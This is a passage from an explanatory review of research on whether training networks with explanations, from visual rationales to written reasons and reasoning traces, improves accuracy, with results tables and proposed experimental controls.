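| HINT | 71.3% / 38.0% | 51.4% / 32.0% | 36.9% / 27.4% |
| Self-critical reasoning | 71.5% / 37.3% | 51.5% / 31.6% | 37.2% / 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 72.8% / 43.8% | 54.8% / 34.9% | 38.8% / 31.2% |
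| VisFIS, random rationales | 69.7% / 33.3% | 49.8% / 29.9% | 37.2% / 27.5% |

HINT and self-critical reasoning did about as well as ordinary training, which supports the criticism of these two methods. VisFIS did better than both of them, but it did worse than ordinary training when given random rationales.

Part of that last result comes from the harm random rationales do. The sufficiency term hides whatever the rationale leaves out, so a fixed random rationale hides the same objects throughout training, often including those needed for the answer. Ying and colleagues also randomised the rationales for one term at a time on CLEVR-XAI. Accuracy on shifted data fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random rationales for sufficiency, 39.6% for alignment and 41.9% for uncertainty. It was 44.2% for invariance, so that term, like HINT, worked just as well with meaningless rationales.

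The second row of the table is a fairer comparison because that network also trained with objects hidden, using a new random selection each time, so it got the general benefit of practising on incomplete pictures. VisFIS beat it on the shifted tests by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.2 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. VisFIS also improved in-distribution accuracy on all three datasets, which would not be expected from a method that merely made the network forget common answers. These results counter the general objection that human rationales add nothing, but they don't vindicate the two earlier methods.

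The size of the gain is less certain. VisFIS beat ordinary training on the shifted test by 7.0 points in the table, but by only 2.4 to 3.4 points on three other random splits of CLEVR-XAI. With LXMERT, which is more accurate than UpDn to begin with, VisFIS gained 1.1 points on CLEVR-XAI and HINT gained 0.8.

It is also unclear whether the network has to learn to explain itself. The sufficiency term only edits the input, yet on its own it raised accuracy under shift on CLEVR-XAI by 4.1 points. The alignment term, which acts on the explanation, raised it by 4.8. Most of the benefit seems to come from information about which objects matter, which either term can give the network.

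### Plausible and faithful

Researchers had assumed that these methods work by making a network's explanations more plausible, meaning more like people's. Ying and colleagues examined 4 million predictions on CLEVR-XAI and found that plausibility predicts a correct answer only if the explanation is also faithful. They measured faithfulness partly by hiding all but the objects that the explanation ranked highest and checking whether the network stayed confident in its answer. Among the most faithful explanations, the network was right about 90% of the time when plausibility was at its highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was at its lowest. Among the least faithful, plausibility made almost no difference.

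Ying and colleagues suggest that rationales help by making faithful explanations more plausible. The pattern fits this idea but doesn't prove it, since a difficult question could cause both a wrong answer and an odd explanation. Higher average plausibility clearly isn't the cause, because VisFIS's explanations had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the human scores, below the ordinary network's 0.29.

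### Retests on GQA

The gains from VisFIS nearly disappeared when Reich and Schultz (2024) repeated the GQA experiment in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, using about 580,000 training questions instead of 101,000 and a different way of representing objects. VisFIS raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.5% in distribution and from 43.2% to 44.1% under distribution shift. HINT and self-critical reasoning both slightly lowered accuracy under distribution shift. The larger training set may be one reason the gains shrank, since rationales helped most in the original study with between 10,000 and 300,000 examples.

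Reich and Schultz blame faulty rationales. The object detector had found everything needed for an answer in only 30% of the training questions. The usual method, which matches human marks to detected objects by position alone, also labeled more than twice the correct number of objects as relevant. If a cow stands behind a fence and the detector finds only the fence, the network learns to answer "cow" because of the fence.

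They then added the missing objects to the training data and matched rationales by content as well as position. On the shifted test, ordinary training on the corrected data reached 45.4% and VisFIS reached 48.7%. On the test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant, ordinary training reached 62.5% and VisFIS 68.8%. Matching by position alone lowered VisFIS's score on those questions to 66.4%, so better rationales led to better answers. The corrections rely on detailed annotations that most datasets lack, and they did not consistently help on VQA-HAT, where the annotations are much sparser.

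Accuracy on a shifted test is weak evidence that a network uses the right part of the picture. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked whether UpDn's answers on the shifted GQA test were grounded, meaning that they depended on the relevant objects. UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but two-thirds of those correct answers were badly grounded.

### Five controls

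To credit explanations with a gain in accuracy, a study needs to rule out the other causes that came up in this dispute:

1. *Shuffled or random rationales.* If these work as well as real ones, the network isn't learning from their content. Swapping rationales between examples is gentler than inventing random ones, because it preserves how much of each input they mark. Researchers can do the same with written explanations.
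2. *An equally tuned regulariser.* The loss that pushed all scores towards zero matched HINT without any rationales. A regulariser like this should get as many trial settings as the explanation loss, or the comparison will favour the explanation loss.
3. *The same annotation used in another way.* A second network could train on pictures that show only the marked objects, with no loss on its explanations. A third could train further on the annotated examples with the ordinary loss, in case those examples happen to resemble the test.
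4. *An explanation weight chosen without the test data.* Wu and Mooney compared weights on the VQA-CP test questions, and their headline figure of 49.5% matches the best setting in that comparison.
5. *Several runs from different random starting weights.* If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of √(2/n). A gain of one point then amounts to two standard errors only with eight runs of each method.

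The results of the first three controls can be combined in a simple, strict measure:

gain from explanation = accuracy with the explanation loss − accuracy of the best control

On VQA-CP, HINT's gain is −0.7 points (48.2 − 48.9), and self-critical reasoning's is −0.1 (49.1 − 49.2). On the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, VisFIS scored 43.8%, which is 4.7 points above the best control without rationales (39.1%) and 2.9 points above the sufficiency term alone (40.9%), which uses the rationales only to edit the input.

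## Does learning to explain in words make a model more accurate?

In the CVPR Daily interview, Darrell compared training with explanations to asking pupils to show their work. Training with written explanations could mean any of three designs. In the table, x is the question, y the answer, and e the explanation.

| Design | What the network learns | Where the explanation comes from at test time |
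|---|---|---|
| Extra target | x → y and, separately, x → e | None needed |
| Explain first | x → e → y | The network writes it |
| Extra input | (x, e) → y | A person or another system supplies it |

An explanation used as an extra training target can affect the answer only through shared weights, while a network that explains first also does more computation before it answers. An explanation used as input may reveal the answer. A gain from one of these designs is therefore poor evidence that the others improve accuracy.

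### Explanations as an extra target

The largest early test was *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). Like *Make Up Your Mind!*, it used natural language inference, in which a model compares a premise with a hypothesis. More than 6,000 online workers explained the labels of SNLI, an existing dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the premise says that an adult is holding a stick, and the hypothesis says that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The worker explained the label "contradiction" by saying that holding a stick means using one's hands.

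Their network turns the two sentences into lists of numbers and classifies the pair from those. Camburu and colleagues added a recurrent network that writes an explanation from the same numbers, and trained the two together. They tried nine weightings of the two losses and chose 0.6 for the label loss and 0.4 for the explanation loss, which gave the best accuracy on validation data. Over five runs, the average test accuracy was 83.96% with explanations and 84.01% without them. Judging by the variation between runs, a true gain of more than about a third of a percentage point is unlikely. The explanations were often wrong too. The researchers checked some test examples by hand, and among those the network had labelled correctly, only 35% of its explanations were right.

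To test whether explanations had improved the shared features, Camburu and colleagues froze the layers that produce them and trained simple classifiers on those features for ten other language tasks. The network trained with explanations did significantly better than the ordinary one on four tasks and worse on one. A control network that had learned to reproduce the two sentences, instead of explaining them, did better on two and worse on six. So the content of the explanations had some value, but the gains were small. In classifying opinions, for example, accuracy rose from 88.46% to 88.78%.

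Explanations helped more when the network had only a few examples of each class. In *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) used a network that converts each image into a list of numbers and averages the lists for a class into a prototype. It assigns a new image to the class with the most similar prototype. During training, a second network had to write the description of the class from the prototype, which added an explanation loss. They then discarded the second network and tested the first on new classes, without descriptions. In one dataset, ShapeWorld, each of the 9,000 training tasks shows four artificial pictures of the same spatial relation between two shapes, and the network must decide whether another picture shows it too. In the other dataset, the network is given one photograph of each of five unfamiliar bird species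 and must identify the species in a new photograph. It trained on 100 other species, with 20 descriptions of each.

| Training | ShapeWorld | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No language | 60.6% | 58.0% |
| Description as an extra target | 67.3% | 61.2% |
| Description written first, then used to classify | 66.6% | 54.0% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1 point, so both gains from the extra target are real. The content of the descriptions also mattered. Neither the colour words alone nor the descriptions with colour words removed helped as much as the full text. Attaching descriptions to the wrong tasks lowered accuracy on ShapeWorld, but on birds accuracy was no worse than without language.

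A similar loss had failed in an earlier study. Mu and colleagues attributed the failure to that study's use of separate networks for the example images and the new image, only one of which learned to predict descriptions. If they are right, the gain does come from shared features.

The largest gains come from reinforcement learning. In *Tell me why!*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents to find the odd one out among four objects in a simulated room. The odd one might be the only green object, while its shape, texture and size each matched another object's. During training, the agent also had to predict sentences the simulator produced, which described the object in front of it or stated which feature had made a choice right or wrong. It did not have to explain anything during testing.

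Agents trained with explanations solved the task over 90% of the time in both a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional world. Without explanations, agents in the three-dimensional world did little better than chance, and those in the two-dimensional world learned the task only for episodes in which colour or position mattered. In a harder version, the relevant feature changed between episodes. The agent had three trials to discover it by altering an object's colour, shape or texture, before a fourth trial worth ten times as much. Only the agents trained with explanations learned to do this.

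Most versions were run only three to five times, but the differences are far too large to be noise. Two controls also make it unlikely that just any extra loss would have worked. Explanations drawn at random from other rooms had no benefit, and all the two-dimensional agents, including those that failed, also had to reconstruct the images they saw, which contain much more information than a sentence. The explanation identifies which feature led to the reward, information that the reward itself, a single number, doesn't contain.

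### Learning from a larger model's reasons

Explanations written by people are expensive, so Hsieh, Li and colleagues had a language model write them (*Distilling Step-by-Step!*, 2023). They showed PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, about ten worked examples and had it produce a label and a reason for every training question. In one question, Jesse has 16 square feet of carpet, and the task is to work out how much more she needs to cover an 11-by-15-foot floor. PaLM's reason includes the rule that area is length times width, which a small model might otherwise need many examples to learn.

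They then trained T5 models on the labels, with the reasons as an extra target. A prefix on the question determines whether the model produces the label or the reasons, so at test time it can give the label alone. The table shows accuracy for a T5 with 220 million parameters, trained on all the human-labelled data. ANLI is a set of inference questions designed to be hard for models, CQA tests common sense, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems.

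| Dataset | Labels only | Reason as a separate target | Reason written before the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 88.4% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
| ANLI | 43.6% | 49.6% | 43.5% |
| CQA | 62.2% | 63.3% | 61.4% |
| SVAMP | 62.6% | 65.5% | 63.0% |

The separate target improved accuracy on all four datasets, though by only about one point on two of them. It helped even on e-SNLI, where people's explanations had made no difference. But T5 is a much stronger network than the one Camburu and colleagues used, and the explanations came from a different source, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered.

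PaLM also has knowledge from its own training, which probably covered far more text than the small model's. Its reasons may therefore help because they pass on some of that knowledge, rather than because the small model learns to explain. In another comparison, all the small models learned from PaLM's labels, and some also learned from its reasons. Those trained with reasons still did better on all four datasets, so the labels alone don't account for the gain. Swapping the reasons between questions would show how much of that gain depends on their content.

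### Explaining before answering

When the small T5 explained first, as in the last column of the table, it gained almost nothing. Hsieh and colleagues note that three earlier studies had also found that training a model to produce the reason and label as one text could lower accuracy. Explaining first also lowered accuracy for Camburu and colleagues, who trained one network to write an explanation and another to predict the label from the explanation alone. The second network was right 96.8% of the time with explanations written by people, but only about 81.6% of the time with generated ones, more than two points below the ordinary network. However, the better of two explanation-writing networks got 64% of its explanations right, up from 35%.

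Larger language models can be much more accurate when they write out their reasoning before answering. A transformer applies a fixed number of layers to each token. If it writes 100 tokens of reasoning, it makes 100 more passes through those layers before it answers, and each pass can use the text so far.

*STaR* (2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", was an early method for training models to do this without human rationales. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes its steps:

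1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. The training program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers.
3. Where the model was wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. The model trains on both sets of reasoning, and the process starts again.

The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that STaR's gains on arithmetic and common-sense questions are comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. But the starting model must already answer better than chance, and GPT-2 could not improve this way even on arithmetic. *AdaSTaR* (2025) notes that many later versions leave out the third step. EpiCaR reports that selecting only for correct answers often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

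The filter checks only the answer, so it keeps bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by chance. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 60% of questions and guesses on the rest. If there are two possible answers, half the guesses are right, so the filter keeps 80% of the responses, and a quarter of those are guesses. With 100 possible answers, guesses would make up less than 1% of what it keeps. STaR also reports that yes-or-no questions produce many poor rationales.

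Reinforcement learning for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 has the same feature. The model writes several attempts at each question, and a program rewards those with the right final answer. This rewards whatever text helps the model reach the right answer, including text that would be useless as an explanation. It isn't an explanation loss, because it doesn't compare the reasoning with a rationale.

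### Training on the wrong reasoning

If models improve because they learn to reason in steps, training them on irrelevant steps should remove the improvement. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30×30 grid, where a program can check every step. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each training example included the maze, a correct path and a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. The trace lists each cell the algorithm considers, with its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal.

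For the "swapped" version, the researchers gave each maze the trace from a different maze but kept the correct path. For training, they used Wilson mazes, which have no loops, and cave-like mazes, which can have them. The last column shows results on a type of cave that none of the models had trained on.

| Training mazes | Traces | Correct paths, same type of maze | Correct paths, new type of cave |
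|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Cave-like | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Cave-like | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The swapped traces helped at least as much as the correct ones, even though the models trained on them never wrote a valid search of the maze before a correct path. The trace therefore couldn't have worked as an explanation of the path. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths didn't fix the other models' reasoning either. For the model trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes, accuracy on those mazes rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

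A swapped trace is still a proper A* search of some maze, in a consistent format, and may teach the model something about mazes in general, so these results don't mean that any text would work. In a smaller experiment, swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the researchers swapped more. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. The extra computation may also contribute to the gain. Training with the same number of meaningless filler tokens would help separate that effect from what the model learns about mazes.

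Experiments with traces in ordinary language have had similar results. *Position* (2025) describes a question-answering experiment in which training a model on incorrect traces paired with correct answers worked better than training it on correct traces. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-R1's long traces made smaller models more accurate than other traces did, but users rated the R1 traces lowest for interpretability.

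*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on model-written reasoning with wrong final answers could improve performance in mathematics more than training on correct reasoning written by people. This is weaker evidence against the value of good reasoning than it may seem, because a solution with a wrong answer may still contain mostly correct steps. The model-written text may also be closer to what the student model would write itself, which, according to the paper, matters more than correctness.

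Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, separated two stages of training that other studies often combine. They first trained OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, to imitate worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The share of worked solutions containing errors ranged from none to all, and the errors were of six kinds, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. A problem counts as solved here if either of two attempts is right.

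| Worked examples in the first stage | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| About 7,000 correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| About 7,000 solutions, all corrupted | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight wrong sums | – | 69.3% |

Errors in the examples clearly did harm when the model only imitated them. Two of the three kinds of corrupted example ended in a wrong answer, one of them despite correct reasoning, so part of the harm came from the wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, the errors hardly mattered. Even eight examples like "655 + 115 = 26", each laid out as a question, a line of working and an answer, were enough to prepare the model. Misra and colleagues conclude that the examples teach the form of a solution, and that the model then finds reasoning that works through reinforcement learning.

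Chance may have played a large part in the advantage of eight wrong sums over thousands of correct solutions. Eight *correct* sums led to only 60.9%, and it is hard to see why wrong sums should be better. The model could also solve 22% of the problems in one attempt before the experiment, so reinforcement learning had some mathematical ability to build on.

None of this shows that a model's reasoning is usually wrong or unrelated to its answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on artificial word problems with reasoning that a program can check. On problems like those in training, nearly every correct answer came with valid reasoning. The share of correct answers with invalid reasoning rose as the problems got longer, from 0.5% with 15 operations to 31.6% with 23. The corrupted traces show that a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that a model learned from the content of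 the reasoning, but they don't establish whether a particular model's reasoning is faithful.

### Explanations as input

*Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019), from Berkeley, uses explanations as input. Its network predicts how to control a car and can also take a sentence of advice, such as "stop at the intersection" or "there is a pedestrian crossing". With advice like the first example, its errors on two control measures were 4.25 and 3.53, compared with 6.88 and 4.63 for an older network that takes no advice. Much of this improvement may not come from learning from explanations, because the newer network also had a memory and an attention mechanism that the older one lacked, and advice to stop gives away part of the answer.

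The paper also proposes a way to make the advice unnecessary while driving. An added loss trains the network to make its attention map without advice resemble its map with advice, so the advice becomes more like an extra training target than an extra input.

Hase and Bansal avoided giving the answer away by never showing a network the explanation for the question it was answering. Their system searches the explanations of *other* training examples and averages its predictions over those it finds:

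p(y | x) = Σₑ p(y | x, e) × p(e | x)

where p(e | x) measures how relevant an old explanation e seems to the new question x. For this to help, the explanations must contain something that the network can't easily work out from the questions and labels.

They built an artificial task to find out when this is the case. Each question is a list of 20 numbers, and its label depends on a hidden rule. For a list that begins 962, 1, the rule is whether the list has more 80s than 40s. The explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), which means that in lists beginning with 962, the rule compares how many 80s and 40s there are if the second number is 1, and how many 17s and 27s if it is 2.

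With 5,000 training examples and only a few rules, the network learned the rules from the examples and did as well without explanations as with them. With 500 rules, and so only ten examples of each, it scored about 62% without explanations and over 98% with them. Training on ten times as many examples without explanations raised the score to only 87%. The number of examples per rule mattered more than the size of the dataset.

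The network also had to be able to find the right explanation. When Hase and Bansal removed each list's first number, which links the list to its explanation, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. The search system and the classifier each had to be fairly good before the researchers could train them together.

The method made no reliable difference on three real datasets, e-SNLI, TACRED and SemEval. In the last two, a model has to identify how two things in a sentence are related.

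| Dataset | Explanations available | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| TACRED | 169 | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| SemEval | 203 | 76.9% | 76.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. On TACRED, increasing the labelled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.3 points, more than explanations did at any training set size. Hase and Bansal can't tell which of their conditions failed on these datasets. The pretrained network may not have needed explanations like the one in e-SNLI that not all babies are blonde.

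### Where explanations add something

The evidence that learning to explain improves accuracy is strongest when training data is scarce. Hsieh and colleagues found that a small model trained with reasons on 12.5% of e-SNLI outperformed one trained on the full dataset with labels alone. On the other datasets, the model trained with reasons needed between 25% and 80% of the examples to outperform the one trained on labels.

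Marking image regions also helps more when training data is scarce. Tao and Shokri trained networks to tell drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. They then tested whether the networks could tell plain triangles from circles. With 50 training images, marking the relevant part of the head raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 77.2%. With 1,000 images, the gain was smaller, from 84.6% to 91.6%. We would expect this if the explanations narrow the search. But PaLM's reasons still added about a point on e-SNLI, which has over half a million examples, so scarce data can't be the only condition under which explanations help.

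Explanations can also influence which feature a model uses when the labels fit several. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agent earned the same reward whichever feature it used. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Those that had learned to predict explanations about shape or texture chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

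Hase and Bansal ran a similar test with explanations as input, using training examples in which two possible rules always agreed. The explanations did not lead the network to the right rule, and it scored about 75%, which it could have reached by predicting "yes" whenever either rule gave that answer. Training didn't require the network to learn what the explanations meant, because it could get every answer right without them. An agent that has to predict explanations can't ignore them in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues also tried giving their agents the explanations as input, but this didn't help and could even reduce the benefit of predicting them.

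The strength of the teacher mattered more on some tasks than on others. When Hsieh and colleagues replaced PaLM with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX as the teacher, the gain on common-sense questions barely changed, but it fell from 6.0 points to 4.6 on ANLI and from 2.9 to 0.4 on arithmetic. A weaker teacher is more likely to get arithmetic wrong, which may explain the difference.

How specific an explanation should be depends on the task. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned much better from explanations of what they had just done than from true statements about other objects in the same room. In the experiments with the changing feature, they learned nothing without explanations tied to their behaviour. For Mu and colleagues' image networks, describing each image separately brought no major gain over describing the class as a whole, and using more than 20 descriptions per species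 added little on birds. Those networks could learn which features distinguish classes from a handful of general descriptions, whereas an agent has to learn which of its own choices earned the reward.
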